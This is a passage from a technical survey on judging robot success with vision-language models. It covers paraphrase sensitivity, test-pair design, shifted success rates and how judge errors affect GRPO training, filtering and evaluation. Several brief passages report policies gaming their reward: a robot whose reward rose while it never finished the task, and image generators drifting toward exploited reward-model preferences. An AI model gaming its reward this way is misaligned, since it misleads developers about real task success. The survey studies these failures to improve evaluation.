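A judge should also give the same verdict when a change does not affect the outcome. For robot instructions, the most direct test is to paraphrase them. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, collected 2,390 recordings of real robots with known progress and 21,673 checked paraphrases of their instructions, about nine per recording. Some paraphrases replace words, some change the sentence structure, and some switch between describing the action and the goal.

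Many VLMs gave substantially different progress scores when only the instruction was paraphrased, and some verdicts on the same recording changed from failure to success. The scores changed more when the wording was further from the original. Larger models and explicit reasoning did not reliably reduce these changes, but models trained specifically as reward models were much more stable.

If a judge's score changes when the instruction is paraphrased, the judge is responding to wording that has no bearing on success. In the crossed design, this appears as an instruction effect between two rows that should be identical. A stable score does not show that the judge uses the recording, because the judge may predict success whenever an instruction mentions apples and bowls, however it is phrased. A recording-driven judge also passes every paraphrase test, because it ignores the instruction.

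*ReWiND* (2025), which introduces a training method, compared reward models on four wordings of each instruction, such as "close the door" and "shut the door". The scores of two older models, RoboCLIP and VLC, hardly varied between wordings, but they followed the real order of events much less well than those of ReWiND's own model, which had an average rank correlation of 0.74 and was almost as stable. An earlier version of the MiniGrid benchmark, *GridWM-Judge*, similarly found across 13 VLMs that weaker models were often stable because they gave nearly the same verdict every time, while stronger models followed the events more closely but their verdicts were easier to change.

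Average accuracy can hide unstable verdicts when gains and losses mostly cancel out. In GridWM-Judge, Zhang and colleagues reversed the order in which they displayed the frames, with labels giving the true order, and compared 1,080 verdicts before and after. Accuracy fell by only 4.1 points, but 21.1% of the verdicts changed between right and wrong. When they added mild noise to the images, 12.4% of verdicts changed in this way, while accuracy rose by 1.5 points. No single comparison remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

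Some verdicts change even when the input doesn't, as in Gemini 3 Flash's two runs on FailBench's kitchen failures. An evaluator should therefore run identical inputs twice and test a few paraphrases before interpreting any swap. If a judge's score changes by 0.15 between "close the door" and "shut the door", and by 0.20 between "close the door" and "open the door", most of the second change could be sensitivity to wording.

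### How pairs go wrong

A pair tests the outcome only if nothing else reveals it. Li and colleagues set three conditions for the pairs in IsoVRBench. People must be able to see the difference, the edit must change only the property being tested, and the edited video must look like plausible generator output. Robot recordings need equivalent conditions, each of which can fail differently.

**Editing a recording can leave cues that a judge uses instead of the outcome.** Rearranging six segments of a video creates up to five abrupt cuts, and a judge might mark the video down for the cuts rather than for the wrong order of events. An early stop makes a recording shorter, so a judge could learn to associate short videos with failure. When the MiniGrid team moves the goal before the start, even the first frame differs between success and failure. One remedy is to include controls with the same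 cues but an unchanged outcome, such as successes with cuts in harmless places. The earlier first-frame baseline will also show whether the outcome is predictable before the robot moves.

**Replacement instructions can be implausible.** An evaluator can easily create a failure by keeping a successful recording and replacing its instruction. If a language model writes the replacements, they may be longer than the originals or describe things nobody would ask a robot to do. "Put the apple under the bowl" is almost certainly a replacement. A judge could then reject it from the text alone, which is the error the pair was meant to detect. The evaluator can check for this by training a classifier to predict the labels from the instructions alone. If it scores above 0.5 on instructions it has not seen, the wording reveals the label. A crossed design avoids the problem because every instruction is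 correct for one recording and wrong for another.

A replacement instruction can also match the recording by accident. A robot that puts an apple in a bowl has moved a piece of fruit, so "move the fruit" is not a mismatch. Someone has to check that each replacement is wrong for its recording.

**Swapping in an unrelated task is too easy a test.** Robometer gave drawer videos very low scores when the instruction was "pick up the cup", but high scores when the instruction named the wrong drawer. Real failures are more like the wrong drawer. A robot that fails to put an apple in a bowl usually handles the apple, moves towards the bowl and drops it nearby. Swapping in a video of a towel does not test whether the judge can detect that kind of failure.

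If the outcome is not visible, for example because the robot arm hides the bowl at the end of both recordings, a calibrated judge will rely on its prior and give both the same verdict. It will then fail the pair without having ignored the evidence. In IsoVRBench, people compared 45 pairs for each type of edit. They also compared 64 control pairs, each showing the same clip twice, and correctly called all of them ties. Evaluators of robot judges should use a similar check and leave out pairs that people cannot tell apart. They can score ambiguous recordings separately, by whether the judge's probabilities are calibrated.

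### Real failures beside real successes

The best pairs for detecting false success match a real success with a real failure under the same instruction and in the same scene, with no edits or rewritten text. The same policy or operator should produce both, with the same cameras and starting positions. All recordings should be the same length, so that length does not reveal the outcome.

An evaluator can collect these pairs by running a policy repeatedly from the same starting position and keeping attempts with different outcomes. If the policy succeeds with probability *p*, two attempts differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Half of all pairs are usable at a 50% success rate, but only 18% are at 90%, where an evaluator running attempts two at a time needs about eleven attempts for each usable pair. A weaker policy produces failures faster, but they may be too obvious. The most useful failures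 are attempts where the robot completes everything except the last step.

If a judge of computer use also receives action logs, each attempt's screenshots should stay paired with that attempt's log, because a log from the successful attempt would contradict screenshots from the failed one. Deliberately mismatching them is a reasonable separate test of which source the judge relies on, but it doesn't measure whether the judge answers from the instruction.

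Accuracy measured on only a few pairs is very uncertain. In the first version of the MiniGrid test that gives an example instead of a written goal, GPT-5.4 got 4 of 12 pairs right, with a 95% interval of 8% to 58%. With 432 groups, the interval was 28% to 37%. Pairs from the same scene are not independent, so the interval should come from resampling whole scenes.

A judge that relies only on the recording can still pass a test that pairs recordings under one instruction. If failed attempts tend to be jerky, a judge that rewards smooth motion will accept the successes and reject the failures. Adding a second instruction exposes this error. The smallest design that covers both errors has two instructions and three recordings, one of the robot doing the first task, one of it doing the second, and one of it doing neither. The scores below are again invented, and illustrate a judge that checks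 where the robot carried the apple but not where the apple ended up.

| Instruction | Apple in the bowl | Apple on the plate | Apple dropped beside the bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the apple in the bowl" | 0.9 (correct: yes) | 0.1 (correct: no) | 0.8 (correct: no) |
| "Put the apple on the plate" | 0.1 (correct: no) | 0.9 (correct: yes) | 0.1 (correct: no) |

The first two columns match those of the grounded judge, with the same interaction of 0.4. Only the recording of the dropped apple reveals the false success. The judge gave the same recording a low score under the plate instruction, which shows that it did not simply accept any attempt to move the apple.

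## Does the judge hold up when success rates change between training and test?

A *prior-shifted split* divides the data so that the link between text and label differs between training and test. Suppose a robot usually gets apples into bowls in the training recordings but usually drops them in the test recordings. A judge that learned to expect success whenever the instruction mentions apples will lose accuracy, but one that checks the bowl will not.

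### How VQA-CP changed the common answers

By 2017, several studies had found that VQA models relied on patterns in the questions. Many models answered "2" to almost any question beginning "how many". Ordinary test sets rewarded this, because "2" was as common there as in training. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, redivided the existing data to remove that reward. They named the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors", and built it as follows:

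1. Merge the training and validation questions.
2. Group the questions by their first few words and their correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" share a group if both answers are "white", but a question about a black dog goes into another group.
3. Assign whole groups to training or test, so that no combination of opening words and answer appears in both.
4. Choose training groups that cover as many of the test set's words and answers as possible, and stop filling the test set at about a third of the data.

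If the "how many" questions with the answer "2" are in the training set, no test question with that opening has the answer "2". A model that always answers "2" then gets almost every question wrong. The fourth step keeps the test fair by making sure that training covers most of the words and answers in the test. In the version built from VQA v2, 99% of the distinct question words in the test set also appear in training, and the 1,000 most common training answers cover 96% of the test answers. The team did not try to change the kinds of images between training and test.

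| Model | Input | Accuracy on VQA v2 | Accuracy on VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer | Opening words | 32.1% | 8.8% |
| Question-only network | Question | 43.0% | 16.0% |
| SAN | Question and image | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| MCB, winner of a 2016 VQA contest | Question and image | 59.7% | 36.3% |

The first row would be zero on VQA-CP if the human annotators had always agreed on the answer. SAN and the question-only network both lost 27.1 points. SAN scored 9.0 points higher than the question-only network on each data set, so most of its ordinary score came from something a model could learn without images. On number questions, SAN fell from 34.6% to 11.1%.

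Larger models did not solve the problem. In *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022) tested two models pretrained on millions of captioned images. The models still scored 22 to 26 points lower on VQA-CP than on VQA v2.

VQA-CP is harsher than a change in answer frequencies, because the correct test answers never appear in training for questions with the same opening words. Applying the same procedure to success detection would put all the successful apple attempts in training and all the failed ones in the test. A judge trained on that split would never see a failed apple attempt, so its errors could come from that lack of examples as well as from relying on the instruction. A milder change in success rates is a better test because the judge can still see both outcomes in training.

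### High scores without better vision

Over the next few years, researchers designed many methods to do well on VQA-CP. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) showed that a method could score well without using images better. In VQA-CP, an answer that is common in training is usually rare in the test, and vice versa. The team wrote a program that never sees an image. It counts how often each answer follows each question opening in training, then picks answers at random with those frequencies inverted. If 80% of the training answers to an opening are "yes" and 20% are "no", it outputs "no" 80% of the time.

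| Method | Yes-or-no accuracy, training mix of answers | Yes-or-no accuracy, VQA-CP test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 79.5% | 43.0% |
| Random answers, inverted frequencies | 55.4% | 83.3% |
| Standard model, first choice always discarded | 44.1% | 82.4% |
| Standard model, trained to avoid the correct answer when the image is random | 64.2% | 83.9% |

The random program beat every published method on yes-or-no questions, and also on number questions, where it scored 49.3%. The first column shows how much each trick lowers accuracy on 8,000 questions that the team held out of the VQA-CP training set.

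Most researchers did not see this drop in accuracy because they checked ordinary accuracy by retraining their method on VQA v2. Answers there are more evenly balanced, so a method that inverts answer frequencies has less imbalance to invert. For the method in the last row, overall accuracy fell by 10.5 points on the held-out questions but by 2.7 points after retraining on VQA v2.

VQA-CP also has no validation set, which developers need to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Many used the test set instead, and *Towards Robust Visual Question Answering* (2022) acknowledges doing so for its own results. A developer who does this can unintentionally exploit the reversal, because the settings that invert the training answers score best on the test set.

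Other methods depend on the split more directly. *AdaVQA* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, 2021) adjusts the training loss according to how often each answer follows each type of question. The same grouping defines VQA-CP, so the gain of about 15 points may not carry over to other kinds of shift. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (2022) therefore introduced a benchmark with several shifts, each based on a different shortcut, so that a method tailored to one would not pass them all.

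Removing language bias can also remove useful information. Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual VQA*, distinguish a good use of the question, such as inferring that the answer must be a colour, from a bad one, such as assuming that bananas are yellow. In their comparison, the earlier method LM+H raised a standard model from 39.7% to 52.0% on VQA-CP but lowered it from 63.5% to 56.4% on VQA v2. Their own method reached 49.7% on VQA-CP with no loss on VQA v2, although the VQA v2 result comes from the retraining that Teney and colleagues criticise. For a reward judge, the good use of the instruction is to learn what counts as success, and the bad use is to guess how likely success is.

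### Two task families and three judges

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of its attempts at putting apples in bowls and 20% of its attempts at threading needles, and an evaluator has 100 attempts at each. Three invented judges learned from data with the same rates:

- The first uses only the instruction. It accepts every apple attempt and rejects every needle attempt.
- The second sees the outcome clearly in 60% of recordings, whether the attempt succeeded or failed. When the robot arm blocks the view, it answers from the instruction, as the first judge does.
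- The third uses only the recording, and misjudges 20% of successes and 20% of failures.

The evaluator tests them at the original rates, with the two rates exchanged, and with equal numbers of successes and failures for each instruction.

| Judge | Original rates | Exchanged rates | Balanced within each instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Recording, with the instruction as a fallback | 92% | 68% | 80% |
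| Recording only | 80% | 80% | 80% |

At the original rates, the first and third judges look equally good, although the first never uses the recording. Balancing within each instruction separates those two but gives the second and third the same score, while exchanging the rates separates all three.

The balanced test measures how well a judge tells success from failure when the instruction does not predict the outcome. A developer choosing a reward for a single task mainly needs this test, run on that task. The exchanged test measures how much the judge's performance drops when the success rates it learned are reversed, which is more useful for studying whether a training method makes judges depend on the instruction.

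Balancing is also harder to exploit. A developer who knows the rates will be exchanged can reverse the first judge's answers to score 80% on the exchanged test, but the reversed judge still scores 50% on the balanced test.

For a judge that has already been trained, one set of recordings is enough to calculate all three scores. If *H* is the share of successes that the judge accepts under one instruction, *F* the share of failures that it accepts, and *p* the success rate, then:

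accuracy = *p* × *H* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *F*)

On apples, the second judge accepts every success and 40% of the failures. Its accuracy is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92 at the original success rate and 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 at the exchanged rate. On needles, it accepts 60% of the successes and no failures, which gives the same two accuracies.

As *p* rises from 0 to 1, accuracy changes by *H* + *F* − 1. The change is +0.4 for this judge on apples, −0.4 on needles, and zero for the recording-only judge on both. It is positive exactly when the acceptance threshold *c* is negative, so comparing it between instructions, like comparing *c*, helps separate general leniency from reliance on the instruction.

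AUROC has the same weakness as accuracy when it is computed across several instructions. If the first judge scores every apple attempt 0.8 and every needle attempt 0.2, its AUROC, counting ties as half, is 0.80 at the original rates, 0.20 at the exchanged rates, and 0.50 within either instruction. Although AUROC does not depend on the overall success rate, it changes with the differences in success rate between instructions.

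An evaluator who doesn't know the success rates in a commercial VLM's training data can't deliberately build a test set that reverses them. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) avoids this problem for VQA by asking each model the question with a blank image to find its default answer. It then selects the questions where that default is wrong for the real image and counts how often the model still gives it. An evaluator could similarly run a success detector on a blank recording with each instruction, and split the instructions by whether the detector accepted or rejected the blank. The evaluator would then compare how often the detector accepts real failures in each group.

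### Success rates change as the policy learns

A reward judge faces shifting success rates even in ordinary use. Robot data sets often contain mostly successes, but a policy may fail most of the time early in training and almost always succeed later. If the policy improves from 20% to 97% on the apple task, the accuracy of a judge that accepts every apple attempt also rises from 20% to 97%, even though the judge still accepts every failure.

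If a judge is calibrated at the old success rate and only that rate changes, one can correct its probability by dividing the judge's odds by the old prior odds and multiplying by the new ones. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a paper about language models whose sources conflict, states these conditions. For the earlier apple recording with a blocked view, a drop in the success rate from 80% to 20% changes the odds from 2 to 2 ÷ 4 × 1/4 = 1/8, and the probability from 67% to 11%.

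The second condition can fail as a policy learns, because the remaining failures may be of a different kind. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang et al., 2026) studied a simulated robot that had to place a cube in a tray. One common failure was a hover, in which the robot held the cube over the tray without letting go. The judge, an open VLM called Qwen3.8-27B, saw one final image from a low camera in front of the tray. When the cube was below the tray's rim, the rim could hide the gap under the cube.

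The team compared an untrained controller with one they repeatedly refitted to its own successful attempts. The simulator determined which attempts succeeded, so the judge's errors did not affect training. Across 10,000 attempts with each controller, the average success rate was 66.8% without training and 97.0% with it.

| | Untrained controller | Trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| Hovers | 1,592 | 175 |
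| Hovers the judge accepted | 497 (31%) | 86 (49%) |
| Accepted, cube below the rim | 431 of 499 (86%) | 82 of 91 (90%) |
| Accepted, cube at or above the rim | 66 of 1,093 (6%) | 4 of 84 (5%) |

Training greatly reduced the number of false successes, but the judge accepted a larger share of the failures that remained. Its acceptance rate at each height hardly changed, but the overall rate rose because about half of the remaining hovers were below the rim, compared with less than a third before.

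The task stayed the same, so a prior attached to the instruction cannot explain the rise. A judge can therefore become less reliable as success rates change without answering from the instruction. An evaluator who used the early value of *F* to predict later accuracy would also have expected too few false successes.

It is unclear how far this result generalises, because it comes from one task, one judge and one camera, with a scripted controller instead of a neural network. Refitting the controller to all its attempts, including failures, had already raised the acceptance rate for hovers to 41%, so much of the effect may come from the fitting procedure.

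### Specialised detectors on unfamiliar data

FailBench, with its 14 sources, includes one fairly clean case of a changed success rate. As described earlier, RoboFAC-7B's published accuracy was 80.6% on recordings of which 79.7% were failures, so answering "failure" every time would have scored almost as well. Navasardyan and colleagues checked whether this explained the score. They took the model's error rates from their balanced sample of the same recordings, where it accepted no failures and 6.7% of the successes. Applying those rates to the original 960 failures and 244 successes gives

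(960 × 1.00 + 244 × 0.067) / 1,204 = 0.811

which is within half a point of the published figure. The robots and cameras were the same in both sets, so the change in the mix of outcomes accounts for nearly all of the fall to a balanced accuracy of 0.53. But RoboFAC-7B rejects almost everything, whatever the instruction, so this is a constant answer and not reliance on the instruction as defined at the start.

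The test set for ViFailback, another failure detector, has the same problem. It contains 445 failures and 55 successes, so always answering "failure" scores 89.0%. The general-purpose model that ViFailback-8B was built from has a published score of 90.0%.

Navasardyan and colleagues also compared each of the five specialised detectors with the general-purpose model it was fine-tuned from, using the same prompts and recordings. The scores are average balanced accuracy over 13 of the 14 sources, because the fourteenth contains no successes.

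| Specialised detector | Base model | Detector's score | Base model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | InternVL3-8B | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | PaliGemma2-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

None of the detectors beat its base model on average. Guardian beat its base model on the two sources its own developers had released, scoring 0.85 against 0.56 on one and 0.74 against 0.58 on the other. On the remaining 11 sources, Guardian averaged 0.60 and its base model averaged 0.64. RoboFAC-7B did worse than its base model even on the source its own developers had released, scoring 0.53 against 0.68.

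Four FailBench sources have equal numbers of successes and failures within each task or recording session, so a judge that used only the instruction should score about 0.5 on them. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.71 and 0.83, so it was getting useful information from the recordings. RoboFAC-7B scored between 0.50 and 0.55. RoboReward-8B scored between 0.53 and 0.73. Its base model scored between 0.68 and 0.82, doing better than RoboReward-8B on three of the four sources and 0.01 worse on the other.

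A more recent detector, RoboJev-27B, shows a similar pattern at higher accuracy. Chen built it by fine-tuning an open VLM, JEV-27B-VL, on 52,598 recorded attempts. RoboJev-27B receives the instruction, ten frames from the main camera and, where available, the final frame from each other camera. The base model received the same input in the comparison below.

| Test | Measure | RoboJev-27B | Base model |
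|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101 arm, 268 attempts | Balanced accuracy | 95.2% | 88.1% |
| Two SO-101 tasks absent from robot training, 80 of those attempts | Balanced accuracy | 92.5% | 91.3% |
| Labs and robots absent from robot training, 459 attempts | Balanced accuracy | 78.2% | 79.4% |
| Labs and robots absent from robot training, 459 attempts | AUROC | 0.890 | 0.900 |

Fine-tuning added 7 points on the familiar arm, but its advantage on the two new tasks amounts to a single attempt. On unfamiliar labs and robots, the base model was slightly ahead, although the 95% interval for the difference in AUROC includes zero. RoboJev's probabilities were also less reliable in these unfamiliar settings. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual success rates, rose from 0.032 on the SO-101 to 0.148, and the model often underestimated the chance of success.

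Chen had tried to limit the damage by penalising the model for departing from the base model's verdicts on some of the training sources. A version without this penalty had an AUROC of only 0.847 on the unfamiliar labs and robots, but Chen trained each version only once. Chen also looked at the test sets during development, a milder form of the problem with VQA-CP, so even these scores may be somewhat too high.

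General-purpose models did well in the TOPReward experiments too. Chen and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-8B, which was not trained on robot rewards, had an AUROC of 0.939 on 279 attempts, compared with 0.930 for Robometer-4B, which was. The successes and failures in that test seem to come from mostly different tasks, so the instruction may have helped either model.

These comparisons show that specialised training often fails to carry over, but they do not isolate the effect of relying on the instruction, because moving to another laboratory changes the robot, cameras, objects and instruction style along with the success rate. In RoboJev's tests, 41% of the SO-101 attempts succeeded, compared with 57% of those from unfamiliar labs and robots, but that difference is small beside everything else that changed. A detector could lose accuracy only because a certain gripper was missing from its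 training data.

A cleaner experiment would keep the robot, cameras and tasks the same and train two copies of a judge. One copy would learn from data in which 80% of apple attempts and 20% of needle attempts succeed, and the other from data with those rates swapped. Both would judge the same balanced set of new recordings. If the first copy accepted more failed apple attempts than the second, and the second accepted more failed needle attempts, the success rates in training would be the likely cause. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show whether the difference was larger than the random variation between training runs.

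## What does an instruction-driven reward do to a policy trained on it?

The harm from a judge that answers from the instruction depends on which scores a developer compares. Reinforcement learning often compares attempts at the same task, which share an instruction, so the instruction cannot favour one attempt over another. Data filters and evaluations often compare attempts at different tasks, where one attempt can score higher because of its instruction.

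### Comparing attempts at one task

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train language models and VLMs, the policy attempts the same task several times. Each attempt then gets an *advantage*, which measures how it did relative to the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If the score depends only on the instruction, every attempt in the group gets the same reward, which equals the mean. Every advantage is then zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group, whether the score was 0.1 or 0.9. (Programs usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

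The subtraction also removes any fixed bonus a judge adds for a particular instruction. Suppose a judge is biased toward success on apple tasks, so it scores successful attempts 0.75 and failed ones 0.60. Subtracting the mean removes the bonus and keeps the 0.15 difference. But if the developer first applies a threshold of 0.5, both kinds of attempt count as successes and the difference disappears.

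*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives how GRPO behaves when a yes-or-no judge makes mistakes. As before, *H* is the share of successes that the judge accepts, and *F* is the share of failures that it accepts. In a large group, the average advantage of a success exceeds that of a failure by *H* − *F* divided by the standard deviation of the verdicts. With a 40% success rate, this difference is 2.04 for a perfect judge and 0.96 for one that accepts 95% of successes and 50% of failures, so the policy initially learns about half as fast. If *H* equals *F*, training favours neither successes nor failures, and if *F* is larger, it favours failures. When the team added artificial errors to the rewards of a small language model learning to write Python, the model improved if *H* was larger than *F* and got worse if *F* was larger.

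In their analysis, a judge with *H* above *F* slows learning but does not change its final result. This assumes that all failures are equally likely to pass. Real judges accept some failures more often than others, and a policy can learn to produce those. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot on a nut-assembly task with a VLM's verdict as the only reward. The VLM often reported success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut. Over five runs, the reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

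The instruction never changed, so a reward that depended only on it could not have risen like this. A judge that misreads the recording can therefore do more damage to a policy trained on a single task than one that ignores the recording.

### When only noise is left

Scores from a real model usually vary a little. Suppose a judge that ignores the recording gives four attempts 0.90, 0.91, 0.89 and 0.90. The mean is 0.90 and the standard deviation is about 0.007, so the advantages are 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0. A perfect judge that saw two successes and two failures would give 1, 1, 0 and 0, with advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives a meaningless difference of 0.01 a larger advantage than a real success.

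Yes-or-no verdicts have the same problem. If a judge accepts 99% of attempts whatever happens in them, about 8% of groups of eight will contain at least one random rejection. When there is exactly one, the rejected attempt has an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven have +0.38 each.

Random errors in the judge's scores make training slower and less stable, but they mostly cancel over many groups because they push the policy in no consistent direction. A consistent preference, even a small one, keeps pushing the policy the same way. If a judge adds 0.01 for smooth motion and otherwise gives every attempt the same score, GRPO will train the policy to move smoothly.

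*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) describes this effect in image generators and calls it *illusory advantage*. Reward models gave similar images nearly identical scores, and the division magnified small biases. The scores kept rising while the generator drifted towards unnaturally dark images with one reward model and oversaturated images with another. *Pref-GRPO* instead compares the images in pairs and uses each image's win rate as its reward. This works only if the judge can tell which image is better. A judge that ignored the images would produce random win rates, and the division would magnify the differences between them too.

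A simpler remedy is to leave out the division, as in *Dr. GRPO*, a variant introduced in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). The advantages in the example are then 0, +0.01, −0.01 and 0, so the noise stays tiny compared with the difference of 1 between a real success and a real failure. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division made text better and more varied when the rewards were noisy scores from a learned model, but had little effect when they were sparse and noise-free. *GARDO* (2025) found that the same change reduced the exploitation of reward models in image generation.

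Leaving out the division also changes how much each task counts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with the division, a small improvement on a task with success rate *p* has a weight of 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)). The weight is 2.0 at a success rate of 50% and 5.9 at 97%. Without the division, the weight is the same at every success rate.

The change can also make results worse when training combines several rewards. In *GDPO* (2026), a small language model learned to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. When trained with the division, the model formatted 76% of its outputs correctly. When trained without it, the model's calls were almost as accurate, but none of its outputs had the correct format.

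Even a group with no useful reward can change the policy, because training usually includes other terms. One common term keeps the policy close to its starting point, and another rewards varied output. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found that these terms dominated the updates when rewards hardly varied within a group. The language-model agents they trained drifted towards reasoning that was much the same for every input. To prevent this, they train only on the tasks whose rewards vary most. This would remove groups in which a judge gave every attempt the same verdict. But if the judge ignores the recording, the remaining groups would be those with random rejections.

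### Comparing attempts at different tasks

*Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026), which trains a model to break the safeguards of VLMs, describes two methods that do not keep the groups separate. One subtracts a running average of all past rewards, and the other standardises the rewards across the whole batch.

Suppose a batch has four attempts at putting apples in bowls and four at threading needles, and the judge scores every apple attempt 0.9 and every needle attempt 0.3. The batch mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so every apple attempt gets an advantage of +1 and every needle attempt gets −1, whether or not the robot succeeded.

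This is less harmful than it looks if the developer chooses the tasks. The policy cannot make every way of attempting the apple task more likely, because their probabilities add up to 1, so the effects cancel when averaged over all the attempts it might make. In a small batch, though, training reinforces whatever the robot happened to do with the apples and discourages whatever it happened to do with the needles. If the robot chooses what to practise, the bias no longer cancels, because the robot would learn to choose the apple task.

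### Filtering data

Suppose a robot has made 1,000 attempts at a task and 400 succeeded. A judge that accepts 95% of successes and 50% of failures keeps 380 successes and 300 failures. Of the 680 attempts in the filtered data, 56% are successes, up from 40%.

In terms of odds, the filter does the following:

odds of success after filtering = odds before × *H*/*F*

Here the odds rise from 0.67 to 0.67 × 0.95/0.50 = 1.27. If the judge accepts successes and failures equally often, *H*/*F* is 1 and the filter only makes the data set smaller. A strict judge can work well because the change in the odds depends on the ratio of the two rates. One that accepts 60% of successes and 10% of failures would keep 300 attempts, 80% of them successes.

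An instruction-driven filter can seem to improve a dataset that mixes tasks. Suppose 500 apple attempts succeeded 80% of the time and 500 needle attempts succeeded 20% of the time. A judge that accepts every apple attempt and rejects every needle attempt raises the overall success rate from 50% to 80%. But the apple data still contain all 100 failures, and the filter has discarded all 100 successful needle attempts, which are probably the most valuable recordings. Developers should compare each instruction's success rate before and after filtering.

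### Evaluating policies

When a judge measures a policy whose true success rate is *p*, the rate it reports is

measured success rate = *H* × *p* + *F* × (1 − *p*)

The same judge scores a policy that succeeds 40% of the time at 68%, and one that succeeds 60% of the time at 77%. The order is right, but the difference shrinks from 20 points to 9 because the judge's errors multiply it by *H* − *F* = 0.45. If *H* equals *F*, all policies get the same score on the task.

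Someone who knows the judge's error rates can recover the true rate as (measured rate − *F*)/(*H* − *F*). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen (1978), and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, with the error rates estimated from human labels. The correction also divides any error in the measured rate by *H* − *F*, so a 2-point error becomes 4.4 points when *H* − *F* is 0.45 and 40 points when it is 0.05.

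Comparisons between tasks can reverse if the judge is more lenient about some instructions than others. Suppose a policy succeeds at 40% of apple attempts and 60% of needle attempts. The judge accepts 95% of successes on both tasks, but 80% of the apple failures and only 10% of the needle failures. The measured success rates are 0.38 + 0.48 = 86% for apples and 0.57 + 0.04 = 61% for needles. A developer would conclude that the needle task needs more work, even though the policy fails more often with apples.

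Comparisons between policies can also go wrong if the judge's error rates depend on the policy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two language models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, *H* − *F* was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates could favour the wrong model with high confidence. These tests were text-only, but the same problem arose in the simulated cube task described earlier, where the judge accepted a larger share of hovers after training. Human labels should therefore cover each combination of policy and instruction.

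### A robot trained on three rewards

Lee and colleagues tested their grading model, RoboReward-8B, as a reward on a real robot arm. They started from a policy pretrained on many tasks and improved it on two new ones, placing a toy monkey on a towel and opening a drawer. The reward came from a person, RoboReward-8B or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for reasoning about robots. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

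| Reward | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each run trained on one task, so a score that depended only on the instruction could not have distinguished good attempts from bad ones. The gains with RoboReward-8B are therefore strong evidence that its scores depended on the recordings on these tasks. That may not be true on other tasks, since the same model accepted all 30 kitchen failures in FailBench. Its scores may also rank attempts usefully even when it accepts too many of them.

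Gemini's small gain on the monkey task is one extra success in 20 trials, and it does not show what went wrong. Lee and colleagues report several of its errors, including one on "pull the drawer out", where it gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. The instruction was the same, so the difference came from the recordings. When asked to describe the failed attempt, the model wrote that the gripper closed around the handle and dragged the box. Lee and colleagues suggest that it fills in a typical story from partial evidence. It would then be relying on expectation, but that differs from giving a score that the recording hardly affects.

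In simulation, the team also trained policies with versions of a reward model that differed in accuracy. Accuracy on held-out recordings had a correlation of 0.83 with the success of the resulting policies. Both experiments show that better judges produce better policies, but neither isolates the effect of relying on the instruction, because the judges differed in many other ways.

### Selecting actions by progress

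Hu and colleagues used progress models to filter training data. They collected 4,096 attempts at LIBERO-Long, a set of long simulated manipulation tasks, of which 2,204 succeeded. They cut the attempts into chunks of ten actions, kept the chunks in which the progress score rose, and trained a policy to imitate them.

| Chunks kept | Share of data kept | Policy's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 44.2% |
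| Chosen by LRM | 13.7% | 38.6% |
| Chosen by Robometer | 89.5% | 46.8% |
| Chosen by TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-32B | 67.9% | 47.6% |
| All chunks from successful attempts | 38.5% | 52.6% |
| Chosen by ARS | 66.9% | 57.9% |
| Chosen by ARS, given each attempt's true outcome | 60.3% | 62.2% |
| Chosen by the simulator's own record of progress | 57.2% | 66.5% |

A score that depended only on the instruction would never rise, so this rule would keep nothing. If the score only tracked elapsed time, the rule would keep everything and the policy would match the first row. Robometer came close to the second case, keeping nearly 90% of the data and improving the policy by only 2.6 points. This fits its tendency to report progress even when the robot moves the wrong object.

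ARS and TOPReward kept almost the same share of the data, but the resulting policies differ by 10.3 points, so the choice of chunks mattered as well as their number. The two methods also used different underlying models. A further comparison removes that difference by keeping the same 27B model throughout:

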